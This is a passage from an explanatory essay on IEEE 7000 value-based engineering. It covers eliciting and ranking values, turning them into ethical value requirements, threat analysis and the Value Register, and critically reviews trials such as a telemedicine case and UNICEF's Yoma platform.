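| Term | Meaning | Shop app | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core value | A value that is central for this system in its context, usually wanted for its own sake | Helpfulness | Security |
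| Value quality ("value demonstrator" in the standard) | A way in which the core value shows itself, or something that undermines it | Quick access to sales staff | Confidentiality |
| Value disposition | A feature of the system that enables or inhibits a value | A big green button that summons staff | Encryption |

Engineers can build only what is in the last row. In Spiekermann's terms, systems bear values rather than "have" them: a feature creates the potential for a value, and people then experience it. A help button in a shop with no staff has the right disposition, but customers who press it get no help.

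The vocabulary comes partly from Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values*, Scheler distinguished value qualities, value dispositions and the "bearers" of values, which can be people, things or activities. The engineers added the term "core value". In Scheler's view, known as material value ethics, values are real and do not depend on anyone's opinion, much like the truths of geometry. People become aware of them through feeling. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, a chief executive may think privacy is outdated, but privacy remains valuable and customers can still feel its loss.

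Sorting stakeholders' remarks into these categories takes judgement. One person in the telemedicine trial wondered whether patients might lie on video to get a quick sick note, and whether the service encouraged a lack of accountability. The person mentioned accountability explicitly, but the value expert, called the Value Lead in the standard, had to infer that the remark was also about honesty. Other people talked about controlling their health data, keeping it secure or staying anonymous, and the expert grouped all three under privacy.

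To decide which values are core, the expert can count how often each one comes up. The two researchers did so in this case, but they warn that frequent values can crowd out more essential ones. They therefore tell experts to trust their own judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders. The check matters because by this point one person has interpreted, named and grouped everything the stakeholders said.

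### What stakeholders leave out

People rarely describe a value completely. When asked about a voice assistant, they might object to unauthorised recordings and to the sale of what they say, but few would mention data portability, the right to take their data to another provider. The team therefore looks up each core value in the law and the philosophical literature and adds the missing qualities. This step, called conceptual analysis, comes from Value Sensitive Design. For privacy, the obvious source is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

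The published accounts differ slightly on when the team analyses the values conceptually. Spiekermann and Winkler put this analysis after the ranking in their 2020 paper but before it in 2022. Winkler has the team conceptualise the values, rank them, and then analyse them in more depth. The order could matter because managers who rank privacy when it still consists of two or three stakeholder complaints may not realise how much the value covers.

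### Ranking the values

The team presents each core value, together with its qualities, to executives and stakeholder representatives, who rank these clusters by importance. Spiekermann and Winkler quote seven criteria from the standard. In paraphrase:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system benefits society and does no needless harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can answer for the chosen priorities in light of their own maxims.
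4. It keeps to its own ethical principles, if it has any.
5. It can make the priorities part of its business mission.
6. It protects the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

The second and third criteria come from Kant. The second would count against a retailer that tracked its customers mainly to sell their location data. Under the third, Spiekermann wants managers to support only values that they would want to become universal and would endorse in public.

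Most of these criteria are more useful for ruling out rankings than for producing one. For example, "Protect the environment" doesn't help decide whether helpfulness should come before privacy in a shop app, and the list doesn't assign weights to the criteria. If two rankings pass, the participants have to choose between them.

Scheler's theory goes further by placing values in a natural hierarchy. Higher values last longer, satisfy more deeply and depend less on anything else for their worth. In the telemedicine case, respect among doctors would outrank efficiency, since one can always ask what efficiency is good for. Spiekermann and Winkler use this hierarchy to explain how a team should handle conflicts, but it isn't among the seven criteria.

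They also insist that the ranking does not treat values as trade-offs. For example, early airport body scanners exposed passengers' bodies, so security seemed to require giving up privacy, until a manufacturer displayed passengers as stick figures instead. Good design can often resolve a conflict this way, but not always. A team with a fixed budget also has to work on some values before others, which is a large part of why it needs a ranking.

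Stopping is also an option. If the likely harms outweigh the benefits, the team and management should decide not to build the system.

### Privacy or helpfulness in the shop

Two groups of students at Vienna University of Economics and Business analysed the shop app. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and it named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group worked without the list, visited the shop, talked with older customers and concluded that helpfulness was the most important value the app could offer. They also learned that privacy became secondary for these customers once sharing their location got them real help.

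Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, presents this as priming, in which a list steers people towards the values on it and away from what matters in the situation. The comparison is too weak to show that. Only the group without the list visited the shop, and the visit alone might explain why those students thought of helpfulness. The groups also seem to have answered different questions, with one naming the app's biggest ethical problem and the other its biggest benefit, so both could be right.

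Suppose the retailer now ranks helpfulness first and privacy well below it. Before the ranking is final, the team has to compare it with expectations from outside the organisation. The seven criteria mention only guidelines, but Spiekermann and Winkler include laws, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights agreements among these expectations. The team then moves privacy back up the ranking, because the GDPR protects customers' location data even if most of them would trade it for quicker service.

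How far privacy moves up the ranking is less clear. In 2021 Spiekermann wrote that this step ensures that privacy ends up ranking above help. A year later, she and Winkler wrote that privacy might come first, or at least rank high enough for the system to comply with the law. The later version is more plausible, because data protection law restricts what a shop may do with a customer's location but doesn't require the shop to value privacy above service. The app could ask for consent, send the location only when the customer presses the button, and delete it afterwards, and its main purpose could still be to help. The retailer would need its own legal advice, because ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that following the standard is not the same as complying with the law.

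### Should a team start from a list?

Spiekermann has two main complaints about lists of values: they leave too much out, and they bias the people who use them.

The first complaint, that a standard list of values can miss what matters in a particular system, is convincing. In 2017, when a user told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad", it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. The first answer expresses compassion and the second toughness. A developer who checked both against a typical list of privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and safety would have no basis for preferring either. Similarly, airport scanners solved their privacy problem by replacing body images with stick figures, but passengers still had to stand with their hands up like suspects. A good list might well include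 dignity, but it probably wouldn't lead a team to examine how passengers have to stand.

Some of the evidence is less convincing. Spiekermann says that help and convenience appear in none of the 84 best-known AI value lists, but that depends on how narrowly one reads the lists. The European Union's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* includes well-being, and getting help when you're tired and lost in a shop is arguably part of well-being. Spiekermann also saw a military project struggle to find privacy and well-being issues in a fighter jet because the pilot had other concerns. This shows that a team can waste time on a list, but not that the team overlooked anything because of it.

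The evidence for bias is mostly the shop example and Spiekermann's observations of similar projects. It's quite plausible that people who have just read the word "privacy" will think of privacy, but a comparison of two groups of students who differed in more than one respect is weak evidence for it.

Lists can also remind people of risks they might miss because they have never experienced them. In the shop example, the customers were willing to put privacy second, and it took the law to bring it back. IEEE 7000 itself relies on lists in several places. Conceptual analysis draws on the law, two of the ranking criteria refer to existing principles and guidelines, and one annex lists typical ethical values. Spiekermann accepts this, calling the usual principles "hygiene factors" that any decent system needs, and objects to lists mainly in the first phase of exploration.

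The disagreement is about timing, and her order seems sensible because a team that talks to people first and consults a list afterwards gets the benefit of both. If a team isn't going to talk to anyone, a list is still much better than nothing.

### Bad wishes and powerful managers

People who are asked what they value may say they want something bad. Students may want sick notes without being sick, and a retailer may want to know everything about its customers. Scheler holds that wanting something doesn't make it valuable, and Spiekermann stresses that finding values means more than collecting preferences.

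A better, practical reply is that when stakeholders with different interests sit together, some of them will notice what others might do. In the telemedicine trial, the possibility of fake sick notes led the team to record honesty and accountability as values to protect. This works only if the people who would suffer, or their representatives, are present. If a landlords' association designed tenant-screening software and invited only landlords, the three moral questions would do little to protect tenants.

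Managers have even more influence, because they take part in the ranking and control the budget. The telemedicine researchers went through the value clusters with the chief executive and recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a platform where doctors helped each other with difficult diagnoses. The chief executive chose equality instead, which meant a service that would quickly refer any patient to a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance.

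Equality is a respectable choice, and it also meant storing less patient data and spending less on protecting privacy. The researchers worried that equal but not thorough treatment could invite the abuse that stakeholders had predicted, but the executive's preference prevailed.

Spiekermann and Winkler propose several protections. Executives should put their names to the priorities and publish them in a mission statement. Stakeholders should broadly support the ranking and truly consent to it, so that top managers can't impose it by "brute force". The company should also collect feedback after launch. Involving managers is still useful, because without them engineers would have to fight over priorities later, with less authority to settle them.

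These protections make a bad choice more embarrassing for a company that follows them. But the company decides which stakeholders to consult, and several of the protections are only recommendations in a paper on value-based engineering, which goes beyond the standard in places. A determined manager could probably still get the ranking she wanted if she were willing to defend it in public.

### Does the process depend on Scheler?

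Many philosophers doubt Scheler's view that values exist independently of what people think, and those who accept it disagree about how anyone could know these values. Relying on feeling is especially difficult when stakeholders disagree. If one feels that security matters more than freedom and another feels the reverse, the theory implies that at least one of them is mistaken, but it gives the Value Lead no agreed way to find out who.

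A team can use most of the process without believing any of this. Engineers already split security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they can split helpfulness or privacy the same way whether or not values resemble geometry. The seven criteria owe more to Kant than to Scheler. Even ranking respect above efficiency requires only the ordinary distinction between things worth having for their own sake and things that are useful for something else.

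Without Scheler's hierarchy, a team can be less confident that conflicts between values have a correct solution. Privacy and health are both worth having for their own sake, and it isn't obvious which lasts longer or satisfies more deeply. In Value Sensitive Design, designers don't assume a strict hierarchy and try to balance such values so that none is dropped. A team that rejects Scheler's would probably have to do something similar, even though the standard calls for a ranking.

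### Many acceptable answers

The most serious worry is relativism. The process allowed the telemedicine start-up to put either knowledge or equality first. Spiekermann writes that what is true, good and beautiful differs for every system, company and region. If almost any set of values can come out of the process, following it does not seem to make a product ethical.

A hospital and a games company face different problems, so even someone who believes in one true morality should expect their priorities to differ. Different results therefore don't imply that ethics is a matter of taste. On Scheler's view, values stay fixed and only their relevance changes with the situation. Spiekermann also expects responsible systems everywhere to meet the hygiene factors, such as privacy, security and reliability.

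The process excludes some results. Treating people merely as a means fails the second criterion, and Spiekermann and Winkler call legally recognised principles the outermost boundary for a company. These principles include the regulations of the target market and international human rights agreements.

This boundary is only as good as the law. To show why fixed rules are dangerous, the two researchers imagine a household robot that always tells the truth and therefore reveals a dissident's hiding place to the police of an oppressive regime. But the regime's law might well require the robot to do that. Human rights agreements would conflict with that law, and the paper names both as limits without saying which should prevail, so the manufacturer would have to decide or refuse to sell the robot there.

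For ordinary products in countries with decent laws, the process rules out some rankings of values but leaves a range that reasonable people could defend. An auditor can check whether the team asked the moral questions, consulted stakeholders and applied the criteria. If the team did, the standard gives the auditor little basis for objecting that the company put the wrong value first.

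## How ranked values become design requirements

After the first two processes, a team has a ranking of core values, each with its value qualities, but these aren't yet specific enough to build a system from. "Informed consent" leaves open what a customer has to understand, and "quick access to sales staff" leaves open how quick. In the standard's last three processes, the team turns each pair of core value and value quality into ethical value requirements (EVRs), designs the system to counter anything that could stop it from meeting them, and keeps records that let other people follow its decisions.

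### Writing an EVR

IEEE 7000 defines an ethical value requirement (EVR) as an "organizational or technical requirement" that serves values that stakeholders and conceptual analysis have identified as relevant to the system. One value quality often needs several EVRs. For informed consent in the telemedicine trial, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest four: meaningful descriptions of what the company does with patients' data, truly voluntary consent, an easy way to decline, and measures that keep people from agreeing to something they don't understand. A company could describe its data use very well and still fail to make consent voluntary by refusing to treat anyone who declines.

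The two researchers also recommend a minimum threshold for each EVR. Without one, a team could meet a requirement to "obtain informed consent" by doing what many European companies do, which is to present long legal texts that lay people can hardly understand, or to cover half the screen with a form until the user agrees. A numerical target for how many test users must understand the form would prevent this. The team uses the threshold again when it tests the system, and an outside assessor could use it too.

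For the fashion retailer's app, suppose that managers and stakeholders have ranked helpfulness first and privacy second. All figures in this example are illustrative. The team might write these two EVRs:

- *1.1.1 (helpfulness, quick access to staff):* When a customer presses the help button, a sales assistant responds promptly. In at least 95% of calls, an assistant is on the way within three minutes.
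- *2.1.1 (privacy, informed consent):* Before the app uses a customer's location, it explains in plain words what the shop collects, who receives it and when the shop deletes it. Declining takes no more taps than agreeing. Of the test customers over 65 who agree, at least nine in ten can explain afterwards what happens to their location.

The first digit stands for the core value, the second for the value quality and the third for the EVR.

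Meeting a threshold doesn't always serve the value behind it. Assistants could set off within three minutes every time but answer only half the question before hurrying to the next customer. The team might therefore also ask customers whether they got the help they needed. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that some values are hard to measure, because one user may appreciate a system's transparency while another doesn't notice it. They also recommend collecting people's accounts of their experiences.

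### Organisational action, threat analysis or impact assessment

Spiekermann and Winkler describe three paths from an ethical value requirement (EVR) to a finished design. Sometimes managers can meet the requirement without changing the technology. Where that isn't enough, the usual path is a standard threat analysis, in which the team asks what could prevent the system from fulfilling the EVR and chooses a countermeasure, called a control, for each threat. The third path is a full impact assessment, used when critical values such as health or security are at stake, the system is particularly risky, or a regulator demands one. In this assessment, the team also examines how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains after the controls.

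The two researchers link the standard threat analysis to IEEE 7000, but for the impact assessment they refer to other standards, such as the German information security agency's guidance on risk analysis. So a claim of conformity to IEEE 7000 is not good evidence that a team did a full impact assessment.

#### Hiring enough staff

The first obstacle to EVR 1.1.1 is a shortage of sales assistants. Suppose customers press the button 40 times in the busiest hour and each call takes an assistant six minutes on average, including the walk. That makes 240 minutes of work, so four assistants would have no slack and customers would soon be queueing. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the share of calls that wait longer than a chosen time if calls arrive at random and vary in length. About 10% of calls would wait more than three minutes with six assistants, compared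 with about 3% with seven. The retailer therefore needs seven assistants for app calls in that hour to meet its 95% threshold.

No software can replace this measure. If the retailer won't pay for seven assistants, it can lower the threshold and record who decided that, or it can drop the app. The telemedicine start-up faced a similar problem. It had put equality first, but a database of specialists would help poor patients only if some of the specialists agreed to treat them at an affordable price. None of the five sample EVRs that Spiekermann and Winkler derived from equality was technical.

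#### Threats to quick help

Some threats remain even with enough staff. The app may place a customer on the wrong floor, so the team designs it to show the detected department and let her correct it. An assistant may miss the alert, so the call passes to a colleague after 60 seconds. The team only has to judge whether threats like these are realistic.

A customer may also refuse to share her location. Consent is hardly voluntary if refusing means getting no help, so the app lets her pick a department from a list instead. This control protects both ethical value requirements (EVRs).

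#### Rating the threats to consent

The team could defend a standard threat analysis for EVR 2.1.1, since a customer's position in a fashion shop isn't health data. Suppose the team chooses the impact assessment anyway, because the law protects location data and many customers are not used to apps.

The team first determines what Spiekermann and Winkler call the level of protection demand. It asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the system did not meet the ethical value requirement (EVR). Customers might learn that a company they had never heard of knew where they shopped and for how long. The retailer could face a fine and lose its customers' trust. The team decides that the demand is high, which justifies stricter and more expensive controls.

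It then rates each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for harm and multiplies the two.

| Threat | Likelihood × harm | Control | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers agree without understanding the screen | 4 × 3 = 12 | One short screen in large type, which the team tests with older customers | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The supplier of the location service keeps the data | 3 × 4 = 12 | A random number in place of the customer's identity, and a contract that forbids storage | 2 × 2 = 4 |
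| A later update sends the location before anyone presses the button | 2 × 4 = 8 | An automatic test that blocks such a release | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Multiplying scores is common in risk management but gives only a rough guide to priorities. An almost impossible catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1), though few people would treat them the same way. Spiekermann and Winkler note that many threats to human and social values are hard to quantify, and they consider it enough to judge whether each threat is realistic.

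If 5,000 customers agree to share their location and the app only just meets its threshold, about 500 of them won't be able to explain what they agreed to. Someone at the retailer has to accept this residual risk or pay for a better design.

#### One design for all the requirements

The chosen technical controls become system requirements. *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, by Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, quotes the standard's term for such a requirement, "value-based system requirement", which means one traceable from ethical value requirements (EVRs) and core values. Engineers combine these with ordinary requirements, such as logging in and searching the stock, and test both together in a prototype.

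At this stage, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding indirect stakeholders to the personas, the invented typical users whom designers keep in mind. In the shop, one persona could be a customer without a smartphone, who would notice assistants repeatedly walking past her to reach people who have pressed a button. The team could then write another EVR and keep two assistants free for customers like her, which would raise the cost of the app again.

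### The Value Register

The team records all this in the Value Register. The standard doesn't seem to impose a particular layout. Four rows for the shop app might look like this:

| Number | Core value and quality | Threat | Control | Person responsible | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1-a | Helpfulness: quick access to staff | Too few assistants in the busiest hour | Seven assistants for app calls | Store manager | About 3% of calls wait more than three minutes |
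| 1.1.1-b | Helpfulness: quick access to staff | An assistant misses the alert | Call passes to a colleague after 60 seconds | Lead developer | Both may miss it |
| 2.1.1-a | Privacy: informed consent | Customers agree without understanding | Short screen, tested with older customers | Product manager | Score 6; up to one in ten can't explain the terms |
| 2.1.1-b | Privacy: informed consent | The location supplier keeps the data | Random number and contract | Head of purchasing | Score 4; the retailer can't inspect the supplier's servers |

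The numbers let people trace decisions in both directions. A manager who wants fewer assistants can see which value that would affect, and an engineer can look in row 2.1.1-b to find out why the app sends a random number.

The team should also keep using the register after launch, although the standard gives less detail about this period. If only 88% of Saturday calls meet the three-minute limit, the team reopens row 1.1.1-a. If customers turn out to feel watched by assistants who can see them on a map, the team adds a value quality that nobody had predicted and derives new EVRs from it.

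### What outsiders get to see

Transparency management determines how much of this is shared outside the project team. Spiekermann and Winkler want the register to list all the values and their ranking, the stakeholders who took part, and where they agreed and disagreed. Executives sign for the priorities, and engineers sign for the level of risk they accept when they choose a control. The register is for project managers and later auditors, while the mission statement is for the public.

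According to its abstract, the standard supports transparent communication with "selected stakeholders", which is much narrower than publication. A customer might therefore read that the retailer "helps everyone quickly and respects your privacy" without learning that one in ten users may misunderstand the consent screen. An honest register lists harms the retailer knew about and accepted, so its lawyers may prefer to keep it private.

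An outsider who does get the register can easily find gaps, such as a core value without an EVR or a threat without a control. She can also look for features that match no row. If the app tracks customers in the background and the register doesn't mention it, somebody added the feature outside the process. She can also use the thresholds to test the app itself. For example, she could show the consent screen to twenty older customers and compare their answers with the retailer's own target.

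The register alone doesn't show whether the team rated the threats honestly or left out a group of stakeholders. A consultant could even fill in the whole document after the engineers had finished. Dated entries and recorded disagreements make the register harder to fake. Spiekermann and Winkler call it "objective proof" of the engineers' intent to do good, which is too generous for a document the company writes about itself.

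The signatures are probably more useful than that, because they record who made a decision and when. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, it took months to find out who had decided to build the misleading software, and when. Spiekermann and Winkler also expect people to take more care when they have to sign a decision. If nobody is willing to sign, the team has a good reason to reconsider.

### Short development cycles

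Many software teams use agile methods, releasing small improvements every few weeks and planning the next ones from what they learn. The introduction to IEEE 7000 describes the standard as "applicable with any life cycle model or development methodology". But the process involves interviews, rankings and threat analyses before much code exists. Spiekermann recalls in Technology and Society that the working group struggled with how to combine this early work with agile development. In a 2020 paper, she and Winkler concede that agile teams would have to do "some backpedaling" and that the documentation takes time that tight budgets often don't include.

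The Swiss researchers Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer tried to close the gap with a method called Ethical Software Engineering. Agile teams write requirements as user stories, short sentences that name a role, a wish and a benefit. The method adds the values that a feature promotes and reduces. For the shop app, a story could read, "As a customer, I want to summon an assistant so that I get help without searching and helpfulness is promoted, accepting that privacy is reduced." The last clause is useful because the team has to acknowledge the loss of privacy, but it also makes it easy to accept that loss and move on. In a threat analysis, the team would have looked for a control.

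Zimmermann and colleagues compared the five processes with common agile practices. EVRs fit well into the "definition of ready", the conditions a story must meet before anyone starts work on it. They found no direct agile equivalent for the concept of operations or transparency management, and only an implicit one for risk-based design. A team that relies on its usual agile habits will therefore probably skip the parts of IEEE 7000 that outsiders depend on most.

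The method fills some of these gaps with an ethical review at the end of a development cycle. The team asks whether the product passed the tests for its EVRs, and whether team members would use the new features and let their closest relatives use them. The method's three creators have tested it only lightly. Two applied it to their own projects, and all three spent half a day applying it to an invented delivery service. They also made some of the standard's concepts optional to attract agile teams, so using the method does not guarantee conformity with the standard.

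In *Towards responsible software engineering*, Kapferer, Stocker and Zimmermann (2024) fault process-centred initiatives like IEEE 7000 for explaining what to do but not how to do it. They propose seven steps, which include deciding whether to build the software at all before anyone writes requirements. They list scaling up the search for values, managing conflicts and detecting "ethics washing" as open problems. User stories with ethical content, a similar method, are also difficult to scale for larger projects, although they are traceable backward and forward, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022).

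Software could do some of the checking. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) turn values into goals and then into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that a program can check for conflicts at design time. In the shop, one rule might require the app to send the customer's location whenever she presses the button, and another might forbid sending it without her consent. These rules conflict when a customer who has declined consent presses the button. A program could catch the conflict before anyone writes the app, but only if people have written both rules. The researchers demonstrated the approach on a network of medical body sensors. This shows that it is feasible, but not that it would save a commercial team time.

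AI agents that write code raise a further problem because they aren't present when a team discusses its values. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, looked at the instruction files that developers leave in their projects for these agents, often named AGENTS.md. One file's instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI" gives the agent very little to act on. Another file listed names such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel, with an instruction to check for different outcomes for people with the same qualifications.

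The second instruction is close to an EVR with a test attached. The shop's team could copy the controls for EVR 2.1.1 into such a file too. Treude and colleagues inspected 25 projects and picked six as illustrations, so they can't say how common this is. They also don't establish whether agents obey the instructions. The team would still need the automatic test in the third row of the threat table, because it blocks a bad release whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

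### Suppliers who give no access

Spiekermann and Winkler report that custom-built code makes up less than 30% of today's software. The rest comes from ready-made modules, whose makers often don't let anyone examine them. The researchers want companies to examine at least their direct partners and any suppliers that handle personal data, and to make sure they can access the relevant parts of those suppliers' systems.

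Small companies can rarely insist on that. The telemedicine start-up had a five-person budget and could not go live without another company's video software, so it might have had no control over how securely the supplier handled its calls. Spiekermann and Winkler admit that finding a more open partner or building the component can be expensive. IEEE 7000 has an annex on control in systems made up of other systems, but like all its annexes it is informative, not mandatory.

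Often the practical solution is to give the supplier less data to misuse. In the shop app, the random number limits the harm even if the supplier breaks the contract. This doesn't work for the video service, because the company can't withhold the patient's face and voice. There, the team can at least record that the control is only a contractual promise, so that the person who signs for the risk knows what she is accepting.

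### General-purpose AI models

Suppose the retailer adds a chatbot to the app and builds it on a general-purpose AI model. Unlike a help button, which does one thing, a chatbot can get questions about anything, including customers' health or money troubles, so the team can't list all the threats beforehand. The team also can't inspect the model closely.

Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, including Spiekermann, applied the value concepts of value-based engineering to a chatbot after its launch in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025). A large European employment service had released the career-counselling chatbot, built on ChatGPT, early in 2024, and users soon complained of false information and biased answers. The researchers narrowed 16,908 sessions down to 187 in which users disclosed something sensitive, such as a disability or financial distress, and examined all 593 of the chatbot's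 outputs in those sessions.

They found nine core values and 32 ways the outputs undermined them. Attentivity had the most problems, in about 26% of cases. For example, the chatbot suggested teaching after someone had said they no longer wanted to be a teacher. It was also too optimistic and neglected risks, such as the low odds of succeeding as a YouTuber.

The percentages apply only to these sensitive conversations, and the researchers judged the outputs without asking the users. Although people told the chatbot about their illnesses, privacy is missing from the nine values, probably because the researchers studied what the chatbot wrote and not what the service did with the data. Conversation logs can therefore supplement the search for values before launch but can't replace it.

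These findings translate fairly easily into EVRs. The retailer could require that when a customer says she can't climb stairs, the chatbot mentions the lift whenever it directs her to an upper floor, and that it passes this test in 98 of 100 scripted conversations. The retailer would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and keep reading samples of real conversations for problems the scripts didn't cover.

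The company that makes the underlying model, like a developer of computer vision, is in a harder position. It can still set thresholds for behaviour that matters in almost every use, such as remembering what a user has said, and share the results with the companies that build on the model. But only someone who knows the shop can write the requirement about stairs and lifts.

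## What trials of the process have shown

A buyer or regulator has little reason to insist on IEEE 7000 unless teams that follow it build better products. The published evidence is mostly about the values and harms that people list when they answer the standard's moral questions, which are easier to count than improvements in a product. A few organisations have also used the method on real projects and reported their impressions.

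### Three products and 71 students

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three moral questions with product roadmapping, a common method in which a company lists the features it wants to add to a product over time. Seventy-one master's students in information systems each worked on one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers modelled on the delivery company Foodora, an invented smart teddy bear for young children, or the platform of the Viennese telemedicine start-up.

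All the students used both methods, in the same order. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they drew up a roadmap based on new technology, the competition and what they thought users needed. They then had six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and reviewed the same product using the moral questions. They named the value behind each idea and suggested features to address it.

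Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into common categories. An idea counted only the first time a participant had it, so a student who put privacy in the roadmap got no credit for mentioning it again under utilitarianism. These are the averages per participant:

| Product | Participants | Harms in roadmap | Harms in ethics task | Value ideas in roadmap | New value ideas in ethics task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
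| Courier app | 12 students | 0 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Smart teddy bear | 24 students | 0 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| Telemedicine | 35 students in 18 teams | 0 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 18.9 |

In their 2022 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler write that "each stakeholder" identified 16 to 19 values on average, a figure that appears to come from the last column. These stakeholders were students, and in the telemedicine case each one was a team, usually a pair.

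According to the same paper, the students as a class found 54 distinct value violations that could arise from the telemedicine platform and 63 positive values that it could promote. Adding these totals could count the same value twice, since the platform could, for example, either protect patients' privacy or violate it. The published study gives a different total of 177 adverse effects across the 18 teams, but several teams could have named the same one.

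### "10 times more" harms

Spiekermann and Winkler also write that there is "10 times more value harm detection" with value-based engineering than with today's ordinary development approaches, citing a 2021 working version of the student experiment. In the published version, the roadmaps contained no harms and the ethics task produced about ten per participant. No multiple of zero equals ten, so unless the working version counted differently, someone seems to have reported an average of ten as a ratio.

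The "ordinary development approach" was also a weak comparison. Nobody asked the students for harms when they drew up their roadmaps, whereas the ethics task began with an instruction to list benefits and harms. Much of the difference could come from that instruction alone. A group simply told to write down everything that could go wrong, and for whom, would surely have found some harms without any moral philosophy. Many real companies also use security reviews and lawyers, not just roadmaps, to find problems.

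Bednar and Spiekermann expected the roadmaps to list fewer harms, but still some. Their students had a lot of training in computing and management, yet none of them wrote down a possible harm when planning features for a toy with a microphone. Making people stop and ask about harms therefore probably helps, even if it is unclear how much the philosophy adds.

### More ideas and rarer ones

The ethics task produced an average of 17.8 new value ideas, a little more than three times the roadmap's 5.4. The paper also gives a ratio of more than four, apparently because its discussion adds the roadmap's ideas to the ethics total.

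The rule against counting repeats makes the ethics task look worse, because it excludes anything already in the roadmap. But the students had already thought about the product once, which may have made the second task easier. The researchers left several weeks between the tasks but did not vary the order, so they ask readers to treat the statistical comparison with caution.

The mix of values also changed. Technical values, such as ease of use, fell from 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps to 5% in the ethics task. Values for individuals, such as free time or control, rose from 19% to 51%, and social values rose from 2% to nearly 11%.

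Bednar and Spiekermann measured originality by how few participants shared an idea. A student whose three ideas were mentioned by 80%, 50% and 20% of the group would score 0.5, which is 1 minus the average share. Roadmaps scored 0.30 on average, meaning that about 70% of the group shared a typical roadmap idea. The ethics task averaged 0.60, so about 40% shared a typical idea from it, such as human contact for the teddy bear.

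This gap is probably overstated, because the rule against repeats affects it too. A student who had put IT security in the roadmap could not count it again, so common ideas dropped out of the ethics task and rarer ones remained. The same problem affects comparisons between the moral theories. The duty question had the highest originality score (0.69, against 0.67 for virtue and 0.54 for utilitarianism) and the fewest new ideas (2.5, against 5.9 and 9.3). It also came last, when the students had already used up their more obvious ideas.

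The three questions prompted very few ideas about the environment. Only about 1% of the value ideas in the ethics task concerned it, and the only environmental value the researchers found was a greener city thanks to delivery by bicycle. Nobody seems to have raised the electronic waste that smart teddy bears would create. A team following the whole of IEEE 7000 would have other chances to consider environmental effects, since the standard adds an environmental feasibility study and a ranking criterion about the environment, but the experiment did not test those parts.

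### The telemedicine start-up

*A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) describes this case in much more detail, using a 2019 draft of the standard. The chief executive and the business plan were real, but students played the patients, doctors and insurers, imagining what such people would say. No actual patients took part, nor did any doctors who might have lost business to the platform.

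The firm had started with 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and privacy. The students' answers yielded 93, though that number depends a lot on how finely one sorts them. For example, the list has separate entries for "self-care" and "self-caring", and for trust and trustworthiness. The 12 values also came from a young firm's business plan, while the 93 came from 18 trained teams, who would probably have come up with more than 12 by almost any method.

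Some of the concerns behind the 93 values were specific enough to be useful. For example, doctors might recommend their friends or take money for referrals. A popular specialist might have no time for the patients the platform sent. People who feared a diagnosis such as HIV might want to talk to a doctor anonymously, and the firm could have offered this as a feature.

The chief executive chose equality over the knowledge-sharing platform that the researchers recommended. He also could have made the firm the first place patients turned to with any health problem, at a high price and with a risk that they would come to depend on constant care. He kept the mission he had brought to the first discussion, that everyone should have access to a good specialist.

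Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that managers become reluctant to change a system's purpose once they have fixed it, and that companies should therefore start value-based engineering as early as possible. But this firm had only a prototype website. If that was already too late, few companies will start in time, because founders usually have a purpose in mind before they hire anyone to question it.

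It is hard to tell how much the exercise changed. The researchers moved privacy above trust in the ranking because of data protection law, but the firm had already named privacy as one of its values and had to obey the law anyway. They also drafted an ethical policy statement for the chief executive to sign. It mentions inclusion, privacy, trust, honesty and accuracy, but not patience or empathy, two of the less obvious values the students had found. The case study ends with a numbered list of requirements and advice on which needed a risk assessment, so it does not cover the finished design or any patient's experience of it.

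### UNICEF's Yoma platform

Yoma, a UNICEF-supported platform for young people in Africa, is a better example of a project that changed course. According to VDI Nachrichten's *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (2022), the method turned a plan for AI-driven talent spotting into a community platform where young people support each other. The telemedicine executive rejected this kind of change.

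Yoma's chief technology officer, Lohan Spies, said that value-based engineering would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". Spiekermann and Winkler quote this from a debriefing interview Spiekermann held with him in 2021. The figure is one person's estimate, and it is unclear what the percentage measures. It refers to the design work, not to how much the platform changed or improved.

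Spies also said he would "definitely use it again", mainly because it favoured what stakeholders value over the usual "founder-mentality". His opinion deserves some weight because he had to deal with the extra work. Evidence on whether the young people were better off would be more informative, such as whether more of them found training or jobs than would have through the original talent-spotting system.

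Spiekermann and Winkler cite the telemedicine and Yoma cases to support their claim that value-based engineering typically leads to "a very different technology narrative", often with a different architecture. Yoma fits that description, but the telemedicine firm, which kept its original mission, mostly doesn't.

### A training provider, cultured meat and defence

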